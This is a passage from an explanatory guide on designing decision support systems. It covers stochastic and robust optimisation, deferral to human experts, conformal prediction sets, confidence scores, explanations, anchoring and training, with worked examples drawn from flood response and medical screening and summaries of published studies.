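Stochastic optimisation replaces the single forecast with a set of scenarios, each with a probability, and looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost across all of them. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026) describes this process as alternating between decisions and observations. The planner makes an initial decision, learns more, and then takes corrective action, called recourse. The initial decision must be the same in every scenario because the planner doesn't yet know which one will happen.

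Suppose the town has to hire buses this morning at a cost of 1 each. Tonight it will need 10 buses (60% probability), 20 (30%) or 40 (10%). If it has hired too few, its recourse is to send boats, which cost 6 for every busload of people left behind.

| Buses hired | Expected cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 190 |
| 16 | 37.6 | 160 |
| 20 | 32 | 140 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

The average need is 16 buses, so a planner who gives the solver only the average will hire 16. Hiring 20 has a lower expected cost, because running short costs much more than having a spare bus. Liu explains that the average is generally the wrong figure to plan with when the uncertain number is part of a constraint, as demand, capacity and staffing often are. For this simple kind of problem, the town should hire enough buses to meet the need with a probability of at least (6 − 1)/6, or about 83%, which takes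 20 buses.

Robust optimisation applies the cautious worst-case rule to a whole plan. The planner specifies a range of possibilities instead of probabilities. Here the robust plan is to hire 40 buses. If the planner excludes a need for 40 as too unlikely, the robust plan is to hire 20.

*Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training a model to make cautious forecasts. In delivery routing, overestimating customers' demand may lead to wasteful routes, but underestimating it may lead to routes that the vehicles can't complete. One setting in the training method lets the decision-maker choose how much waste to accept in exchange for fewer impossible plans.

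Robust planning can also stop a plan from changing completely when a forecast changes slightly. Suppose the repair crew can divide an eight-hour shift between the two sites, and its benefit at each is proportional to the time it spends there. An ordinary solver sends the crew to one site for the whole shift. If the forecast changes from 9 for A and 9.5 for B to the reverse, the entire shift moves from B to A. Tan and colleagues use a form of robust optimisation that is equivalent to adding a penalty for concentrating resources. With a penalty strength of 2, the crew spends three hours at A and five at B under the first forecast, and five at A and three at B under the second. Dividing the shift this way reduces the regret from 1 to about 0.6 when the forecast has the sites in the wrong order, but raises it from 0 to about 0.4 when the order is right. For the forecast of 14 and 12, the gap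 is wide enough that the crew spends the whole shift at A.

In simulated transport and investment problems, Tan and colleagues trained forecasting models through this robust planner. The resulting decisions matched or beat those from the alternatives, including adding robustness only after training. The advantage was clearest when data were scarce, the plan had many parts or the model was misspecified. The forecasts that led to better decisions were often less accurate.

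### Explaining why an option lost

When the buses go to the care home and the campsite, parents will ask why the school had to wait. An analyst might reply with a shadow price, the amount the objective would improve if a constraint were loosened slightly. Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Optimization*, argue that such figures are useful to people who build models but mean little to a nurse questioning a shift or a patient whose operation is delayed. A dispatcher might need to know whether a route will still work if traffic gets 15% worse. The patient wants to know what would make the operation happen sooner, and a regulator wants evidence that the plan follows the fairness rules.

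A useful answer to the parents compares the plan with the one they expected. Evacuating the school would take three of the four buses and avert a loss of 10, while the chosen plan averts 12. The planner can make this comparison for any rejected option by forcing it into the plan and rerunning the solver. Rerunning it with more buses shows whether the number of buses is limiting the plan. With a fifth bus, the town could evacuate the school and one other site, averting 16. A sixth would add nothing, because the remaining site needs two. A council deciding whether to rent more buses would learn more from these results than from a single shadow price.

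Wolfgang Garn and Mehrdad Amirghasemi take a different approach in a 2026 study in the *Annals of Operations Research*. According to the University of Surrey's *We trust AI with life and death decisions*, they train a machine learning model on a solver's decisions, then use explanation techniques to show which constraints mattered most and what ruled out other options. Their example is the knapsack problem, in which the solver picks the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. The bus problem has the same form. The method works alongside an existing solver and can produce statements such as "too many heavy items were selected", which are meant to let people challenge a plan before anyone carries it out. But the explanation comes from a model that imitates the solver, so it can be wrong where the model doesn't match the solver. For a single disputed choice, running the solver again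 is safer if there is time.

Explanations can also backfire. Aydın and colleagues warn that a rejected job applicant can't act on being told that a younger person would have got the job. They recommend making the plan itself easier to follow, even if it becomes slightly worse, for instance by limiting the number of stops on each driver's route.

Sometimes several plans are equally good, so a system can recommend the clearest one without making the outcome worse. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of equally good solutions to a packing problem, with seven to nine items and four to six bins, and asked which was easier to understand. People tended to prefer solutions that were close to what a simple step-by-step rule would produce, had simple contents in each bin and appeared in sorted order. A solver could use these properties to choose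 between equally good plans. However, the experiment measured which plan people found clearer, and a dispatcher who finds a plan clear may still miss a mistake in it.

### Advice that people follow only part of the time

Most solvers compute a plan on the assumption that people will carry out all of it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6%. A plan that would be best if people followed all of it may be bad advice if they will follow only some of it.

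Suppose the care home's residents face an expected loss of 5 if they stay. The optimal plan moves them to a riverside sports hall at six and onto buses at nine, which reduces the expected loss to 2. If they reach the hall but nobody sends the buses, it is 12. If officials follow each step with probability a, independently of the other, the expected loss is:

(1 − a) × 5 + a × [a × 2 + (1 − a) × 12]

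If a is 50%, this comes to 6, so the town would be better off without the advice. The plan helps only if officials follow each step more than 70% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a similar danger in medicine, where a doctor could follow advice to start an unfamiliar treatment and then make a poor choice at the next step.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose including the adherence level, the share of the time that people follow the advice, in the optimisation. If adherence were below 70%, the software in this example would recommend leaving the residents where they are. They also prove that the adjusted advice never does worse than current practice, provided the software has the right adherence level and an accurate model of what people do now. In a simulation of machine maintenance in which the operators' habit was never to repair anything, ignoring adherence lost up to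 13% of the achievable return. The adjustment made no difference when the operators followed the advice at least 88% of the time.

The basic model does not account for why people override the advice, and sometimes they are right to do so. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where workers packed some orders in smaller boxes than the software recommended because the software did not allow for goods that fold or compress. Adjusting the recommendations for orders that workers were likely to overrule reduced overrides by 19% and packing time by 4.5%. An organisation should therefore record each override and the reason for it, and check whether it reveals a missing constraint before treating it as disobedience.

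In Sierra Leone, district and national planners could override the system's advice but seldom changed it much. The overlap between the advice and the final allocation ranged from 0.89 to 1, where 1 is an exact match. Chung and colleagues had trained the staff and presented the advice in a format that the planners already used.

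## Dividing decisions between people and the system

In Sierra Leone, planners could change any allocation that the software proposed. Other arrangements give the system more authority. Suppose that after a flood, residents send the town photos of their houses, and the town has to decide which houses are safe to enter. An engineer could look at every photo alongside the software's advice. The software could instead decide some cases alone and leave the rest to the engineer. Or it could shortlist the possible hazards in each house, such as soaked wiring or weakened foundations, and have the engineer pick one from the list. The last two arrangements can save work or prevent mistakes, but they give the engineer fewer chances to catch the system's errors.

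### Sending each case to whoever decides it better

Under a deferral rule, the system leaves some cases to a person instead of deciding or advising on them. The ideal rule gives each case to the AI or the person, whichever has the lower expected loss. Suppose that 70 of every 100 houses are routine and 30 are unusual, and that all errors are equally bad.

| | AI's errors | Engineers' errors | Who should decide |
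|---|---|---|---|
| 70 routine houses | 2.8 (4%) | 7 (10%) | AI |
| 30 unusual houses | 9 (30%) | 4.5 (15%) | Engineers |
| All 100 houses | 11.8 | 11.5 | Split: 7.3 errors |

The AI and the engineers make similar numbers of errors in total, but splitting the houses between them cuts the errors by more than a third, because they are good at judging different houses. If some errors are worse than others, the better decision-maker may be the one who makes more errors overall, just as a town with a low action threshold may be better off with the warning system that raises more false alarms.

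*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces deferral to work in 1957 on classifiers that could decline to answer. Newer methods, called learning to defer, also consider how accurate the person is. When all errors are equally bad, the software hands the case to the person if they are at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. If the AI is 60% sure what caused a crack, and engineers are right about such cracks only half the time, the AI should keep the case. To learn such a rule, the software needs past cases that record both the true answer and the expert's answer, which many towns will never have collected.

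People's time also limits how much a system can defer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule for when a model should defer to people on wildlife photos from the Serengeti, many of which contain no animal. The model scores each photo from 0 to 1 and defers when the score falls in a range where people are more likely to be right. The researchers chose the range that gave the highest accuracy on past data for a given amount of human work. In those data, individual volunteers were right about 96.1% of the photos and the model about 97.2%. The researchers expected that deferring on only 1% of photos would give higher accuracy than either alone. People would look at about 1,000 photos a month instead of 109,000.

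In breast cancer screening, software can divide the work through triage, sorting cases by risk before people see them. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a feasibility study from 2019, estimated what would happen if no radiologist read the mammograms with the lowest AI scores. One threshold would have cut the workload by 17% but left 1% of the exams with cancer unread. A higher threshold would have cut it by 47% but left 7% unread. A more cautious option is to replace only one of the usual two radiologists on some exams. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two such arrangements. One would have cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine screening had found. The other would have cut it by 37% and missed none of those cancers.

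*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that triage preserved cancer detection and reduced recalls for more tests by 11%. Detection held steady partly because each study had set its threshold to match the screening programme's past performance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* likewise points out that the choice of threshold determines how much workload is saved. Because a vendor's figure for time saved applies to one threshold, a hospital should ask how many cancers the software would miss at that threshold.

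### How people perform on the cases left to them

The figure of 7.3 errors assumes that engineers will still get 15% of the unusual houses wrong when those are the only houses they see. The split does better than the engineers alone as long as that rate stays below 29%, but several studies suggest that error rates do change.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women who had cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists caught 81% but cleared only 67%. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the sample, and the researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed and became quicker to suspect it. The comparison is imperfect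 because the study used different radiologists, who could not see the women's histories and whose decisions affected no patients.

Part of such a shift is reasonable, because the same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a group where half the women have it. Few triage systems would produce a list with so much cancer, so the effect in practice is probably smaller. Still, a hospital that predicts the results of triage from its radiologists' old error rates may underestimate false alarms and overestimate missed cancers.

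The message that accompanies a deferred case also affects people's accuracy. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people photos on which their software had deferred, chosen so that the model was right on about half. With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. When told that the AI had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because they expected a difficult photo and concentrated harder. Showing the model's prediction made people less accurate on average. People also tended to fail on the same photos as the model, so they may help least with the cases that most need a second opinion. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photos that it got right but only 50.5% of those that it got wrong, which is no better than guessing.

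In medicine, a similar message had a worse effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw every prediction. For others, the software withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you". The table gives the results for the conditions whose predictions the software would withhold.

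| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed about as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or concentrated on the conditions with visible scores. Yet before starting, they had all ticked a box confirming that a patient might or might not have the condition when a prediction was withheld. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, but by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group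 was also older and included more physicians. The software in the experiment used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would also show some wrong predictions.

People's error rates can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy women in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' own deferral rule tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead count the cases a person has already handled, because each deferred case leaves the person more tired for the next.

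Both methods did better than rules that ignore fatigue, but only in tests with simulated experts. Tracking accuracy requires quick feedback, and a hospital may not learn for two years that a radiologist missed a cancer. Zhang and colleagues' count treats every case as equally tiring, which may understate the strain of a day with no easy cases.

Before adopting a deferral rule, an organisation should measure how people perform on the cases the rule would send them, when shown the message they would see in practice. It can also mix some routine cases into their work. This uses some of the time that deferral saves, but it keeps people used to normal cases and lets the organisation check whether the AI still handles them well.

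### Building a shortlist with a known error rate

A prediction set is a shortlist of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen frequency, called its coverage. The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose the engineer has to name the main hazard in each house, and a classifier gives a probability for each of five hazards. The town also has 99 earlier houses whose hazards it knows and which it did not use to train the classifier. To get 90% coverage, an analyst takes these steps:

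1. Score each of the 99 houses as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true hazard. If it gave the true hazard 70%, the score is 0.3. If it gave 5%, the score is 0.95, so a high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. For m houses, the position is (m + 1) × coverage, rounded up if necessary. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
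3. For a new house, score each possible hazard in the same way and list every one whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the list includes every hazard with a probability of at least 15%.

| | Wiring | Foundations | Gas | Sewage | Other | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 93% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% | Wiring |
| House 2 | 55% | 25% | 12% | 5% | 3% | Wiring, foundations |
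| House 3 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 16% | 9% | Wiring, foundations, gas, sewage |

The list gets longer when the classifier is less sure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested whether this is useful by comparing conformal sets with fixed-length lists that had the same overall coverage. People were more accurate with the conformal sets.

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, state that the probability that the list contains the true answer is at least the chosen level and at most 1/(m + 1) above it, so coverage here is between 90% and 91%. This is because, if the new house comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of its true hazard is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. In 90 of those 100 positions, the score is no higher than the cut-off and the hazard is on the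 list. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated for the guarantee to hold, but a poor one will produce long lists.

The guarantee holds only on average across all the sets of 99 houses the town might have collected, and a particular set may give a cut-off that is too low or too high. The formula in the same paper implies that actual coverage will be between about 83% and 95% for 95% of such sets. With 999 houses, the range narrows to 88–92%.

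The 90% guarantee is also an average over different kinds of house. Suppose 80% of houses are brick and the rest are timber. If the lists contain the true hazard for 95% of brick houses but only 70% of timber houses, coverage is still 90% overall, but an engineer in a timber house can't treat the list as 90% reliable. The town could calculate a separate cut-off for timber houses if it had enough of them with known hazards. A seawater flood, which damages houses differently, could make the guarantee fail for every kind of house.

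### How long the list should be

If the engineer must choose from the list, they will always be wrong when it omits the true hazard. Raising the coverage makes such omissions rarer but adds wrong answers to the other lists. Suppose that at 99% coverage, engineers pick the true hazard from 80% of the lists that contain it. They are then right about 79% of the time overall. At 95% coverage, shorter lists might raise the 80% to 92%, and engineers would be right about 87% of the time overall. At 80% coverage, they might pick correctly from 98% of the lists that contain the hazard, but they would be right only 78% of the time overall. Of these three settings, 95% coverage would be best for the town.

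Straitouri, Wang and colleagues search for the coverage at which people are most accurate, using a statistical model of how experts choose. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, learn from people's actual choices instead. They assume that anyone who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that contained it. Each answer therefore gives information about many possible cut-offs, so finding a good one takes far fewer trials.

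In one online study, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about distorted photos. Each photo belonged to one of 16 categories, such as dog, boat or clock. People were right 76% of the time without help, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. Except on easy photos, people did better with shorter lists of possible answers, as long as the right answer was on the list.

Conformal sets are not always the best lists to show people, because the method ignores which answers people confuse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert never confuses the second and third answers with each other, but often picks the first answer when it is wrong, and only guesses when the first answer is right. A conformal set adds answers in order of probability, so any set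 that isn't empty includes the first. The expert is right 49% of the time with the best conformal set, which contains all three answers, and 60% of the time with a list of only the second and third.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, but they offer a faster method that does at least as well as conformal prediction if its model of the expert is correct. Their example also shows a danger of maximising accuracy alone. The more accurate list leaves out the most likely answer, so the expert is wrong whenever that answer is true. If that answer were a gas leak, the town should prefer the less accurate list.

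### Whether people may answer outside the list

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested a strict version of their system, in which people had to choose from the list, and a lenient one, in which they could also choose "Other" and give a different answer. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive coverage setting, even though only the lenient version let them give the right answer when the list lacked it.

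Their explanation is that, in the lenient version, people gave the right answer when it was missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the list. This comparison is slightly unfair to the lenient version, because some of those wrong answers were also on the list, and the strict version would not have prevented them. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence that letting people choose answers outside the list did harm in this task.

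A person who can't override the system can't correct its errors. At 90% coverage, an engineer has to give a wrong answer for about ten houses in every 100, even when the right answer is obvious. These errors may also cluster. If a batch of photos is too dark or the flood causes a new kind of damage, the true hazard could be missing from most of a day's lists.

An override helps when the errors people correct outweigh the ones they introduce. Suppose engineers would correct four of the ten bad lists but abandon a right answer in six of the other 90 houses. If all the errors were equally serious, they would do better under the strict rule. Engineers who had visited the houses might correct eight lists and introduce only three errors, so they should be free to leave the list. If the first group's four corrections found gas leaks and its six mistakes led only to extra inspections, the override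 would be worth having for that group too.

The people in the experiment were not experts, had no information about the photo that the classifier lacked, and could do no harm by being wrong. None of this is true of an engineer deciding whether a family can go home. The result therefore gives good reason to doubt that overrides always help, but it is weak evidence for forbidding them where lives are at stake. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues compare their strict system to aircraft controls that restrict what a pilot can do, and accept that experts may need to switch it off in extreme circumstances. The law may also require that people be able to override the system. A town could let engineers choose an option that is not on the system's list if a colleague agrees, then count how many errors this corrects and how many it causes.

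### Narrowing a series of decisions

A shortlist can also limit the choices in a series of decisions, where each choice affects the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* with 1,600 people who played a wildfire-fighting game. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, and at each step the player put out the fire in one burning square while the other fires could spread. An AI agent scored the possible moves, and the system let the player choose only among those that scored close enough to the best.

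One setting controlled how close a move had to be to the AI's preferred move for the player to be allowed to make it. At 0, the player usually had to make the AI's preferred move, and at 1 the player could choose any burning square. Because the range includes both extremes, the pair will do at least as well on average as the person or the AI alone if the designers find the best setting, and the player doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI.

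The best setting was around 0.1, which left players only moves that the AI rated nearly as highly as its top-rated move. Measured by how little of the forest caught fire, these players did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. Most of the improvement over unaided people came from the AI, which already played much better than they did. The small gain over the AI alone is still evidence of complementarity, although choosing the best of dozens of settings may have slightly exaggerated it.

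The researchers call the game a toy. It also has no equivalent of the 90% guarantee, because a spreading fire has no single correct move to check the list against. The designers had to find the right setting by trial and error over thousands of games. A fire service would have to do this in a simulator, and the setting would suit real fires only if they spread like the simulated ones.

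## Presenting advice so that people rely on it when it is right

Players of the wildfire game did not have to judge when to trust the AI, because the software had already removed the moves it rated as poor. Most decision support systems leave that judgement to the person. A flood officer who reads "close the riverside road" can't tell whether the advice is based on a sound forecast or a reading from a broken gauge. Designers can add a confidence score or an explanation, ask for the officer's own view first, require a check, or train the officer on past floods. Each of these can help the officer tell good advice from bad, but has also failed in some experiments.

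### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence score is the system's estimate of the chance that its advice is right. It differs from the probability of the predicted event. For example, when the chance of flooding is 20%, advice to evacuate may have a confidence score close to 100%.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such scores are wrong. The researchers gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers had scripted the "AI" to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. On eight puzzles the label was calibrated, so right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence. On seven this was reversed, and on the other five the label was medium.

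| | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Appropriate reliance, as the paper scores it | 47% | 25% |
| Odds of dropping a right answer for wrong advice, relative to keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, relative to correcting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Miscalibrated labels made both kinds of error more common. When correct advice came with a low-confidence label, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it.

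Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the mismatch between labels and answers, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful. A simpler explanation is that people followed the label. Wrong advice always had a low-confidence label in the calibrated cases and a high-confidence label in the miscalibrated ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of stated confidence. The 18-point gap also comes from an extreme case, since a real model's confidence scores are rarely all correct or all reversed. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. In a pilot, people working alone got only about 26% of answers right, when guessing would give 20%. An experienced flood officer would have more knowledge to check the advice against.

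In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue for deliberately distorting the scores. They used thousands of past interactions to model how people respond to advice, then adjusted the AI's reported confidence to improve people's final decisions. If officers treat a stated 90% as 75%, for example, the software can show a higher number to compensate. The correction stops working when officers learn to take the number at face value, and it gives the wrong result for anyone who enters the number into a threshold formula. For high-stakes decisions, it makes more sense to check calibration on local cases and leave out any score that is poorly calibrated.

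### When explanations help

An explanation can expose a mistake, such as a forecast that relies on a stuck gauge. It can also just make the advice look well considered. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cited several early experiments in which, when an explainable AI was wrong, people using it still made worse decisions than they would have made alone. To account for this, they drew on dual-process theory, which holds that people mostly rely on quick rules of thumb and seldom stop to analyse. An officer relying on such rules may notice that there is an explanation without examining it.

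Whether people examine an explanation depends partly on how much work that takes. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, in which over-reliance varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A camera image of a submerged bridge meets that condition because the officer can check it at a glance, whereas checking a list of forty weighted inputs is as hard as redoing the forecast.

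*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether a partial explanation would make people think harder than a full one. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but according to *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution worked even better. That fits the findings on effort, since a person who sees the whole path can add up its length.

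Explanations that highlight parts of an image, or add another number, have worked less well. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading medical images, accuracy generally fell when they saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that influenced the AI. It rose again when they also saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photos showed the same man. In one experiment, 77 people saw the AI's verdict on every pair and could sometimes also request a similarity score for the faces. They requested it in 12.6% of cases, apparently when they already doubted the verdict, and the score did not remove the doubt. When the verdict was right, they did worse on pairs where they had requested the score.

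A buyer can test an explanation by giving staff some wrong recommendations, with and without the explanation, and timing how long they take to find the fault.

### Whether the advice or the person's answer comes first

People's judgements tend to stay close to the first opinion or number they see, an effect called anchoring. *First Impressions* (2026) found it in online shopping. An AI summary of a product's reviews influenced people's ratings more when they read it before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either order.

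In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) asked 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to read 12 classroom scenarios and choose a teaching plan and a reason for each. Yan randomly assigned them to answer before seeing AI advice, to see the advice first, or to work without AI. Yan drafted the advice with the language model GPT-4 and edited it so that it matched the experts' answer in half the scenarios and contained a plausible mistake in the other half. In one scenario, the misleading advice took a pupil's silence as lack of engagement, although the pupil took notes and finished the work.

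| | Own answer first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the advice was good | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Right when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it did about as well as those without AI, and those who saw it first did worse.

Advice that is wrong half the time would be useless in practice, so the result for good advice matters too. On these figures, answering first gains 16.2 points when the advice is misleading and loses 1 point when it is good, so it improves results overall unless the advice is good more than about 94% of the time. But the loss is uncertain, and Yan's adjusted estimate implies that it is 4 or 5 points, which would lower that threshold to just under 80%. The case for answering first therefore weakens as models improve, unless their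 remaining errors are especially harmful.

A trial with a more accurate adviser fits this pattern. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which compared its analysis with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave its opinion after theirs and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Since the AI was usually better than the doctors, anchoring on its opinion would have done more good than harm.

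The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. Designers can avoid the problem by making the AI record its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

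Another option is to show advice only when the AI disagrees with the person's first answer. Kokje and colleagues tried this with 86 people and an AI that was right about 92.5% of the face pairs. People were right 93.2% of the time, which was not significantly better than when they saw the advice from the start. They accepted less of the wrong advice they saw and rejected less of the right advice. But when they made the same mistake as the AI, the software showed no advice and the mistake stood. These shared mistakes occurred on 1.9% of pairs, which was enough to cancel out the reduction in over-reliance.

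Letting people request the advice did not improve overall accuracy either. In an experiment with 80 people, participants requested advice on about a quarter of the pairs, presumably when they were unsure, and then tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong.

The timing of advice also affects how the public sees a decision. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found, in one of two experiments with imagined consultations, that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor saw its output only after making an independent assessment. Hospitals may value that trust, but it is not evidence of better diagnoses.

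### Forced pauses and checks

Asking people for their own answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes them think before they can accept advice. Other examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to name an alternative diagnosis. Aviation and medicine used such steps before AI advice existed.

Buçinca and colleagues carried out the best-known test of forcing designs with AI in 2021, using decisions about nutrition. The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people were less satisfied with them. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Kokje and colleagues point out that the published results combine several designs, which makes it hard to tell whether each one worked. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in this research, the steps that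 reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also increase mental load and reduce performance.

Forcing people to check AI advice doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Extra thought may help only when people have something to check the advice against, such as a street map that shows a blocked route. A patient's file may contain nothing that settles whether the patient will become violent.

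In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who followed the instructions took 723 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference of 92 seconds. Suppose officers would accept five wrong recommendations in every 100, and a check of this length would stop a third of them. The check would prevent one error in every 60 cases and take 92 minutes of staff time to do so. That time is easy to justify if the error would leave a care home in the path of a flood, but hard to justify if it would send a crew to the wrong blocked drain. An organisation should therefore reserve forced checks for the recommendations whose errors would do the most harm, which also makes staff less likely to resent the checks.

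### Feedback and training

People can learn when a system tends to be wrong, but only if they find out the correct answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have neglected this. They re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies included conditions in which people learned the correct answers.

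The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better or worse a person and an AI performed together than the better of the two did alone. A positive number means complementarity, and the brackets contain 95% credible intervals.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

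The clearest result is that people who had explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the system alone. With both explanations and feedback, the estimated effect is positive, but the true effect could be zero or negative. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. A possible reason is that explanations give people something to connect the system's errors with. An officer who sees which gauges each forecast used, and later sees which forecasts failed, can learn that the system does badly when a particular gauge freezes.

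Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and no study randomly assigned people to receive feedback. Studies that provided feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, although the direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues accounted for the characteristics they had recorded.

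People can also learn from experience to trust a system too much. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A vendor's demonstration that includes only successes could have a similar effect on staff.

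Training should therefore include the system's real mistakes, about as often as they occur. For rare events, trainers can use archived cases. In a town that gets two serious flood forecasts a year, an officer would learn too slowly from live feedback, but could work through a hundred past cases from many rivers in a few days, deciding on each before seeing what happened. The trainer should then check the officer's decisions rather than ask how far the officer trusts the system. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies, found that when people report less trust in a system, they don't consistently rely on it less.

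### When the person knows something the model doesn't

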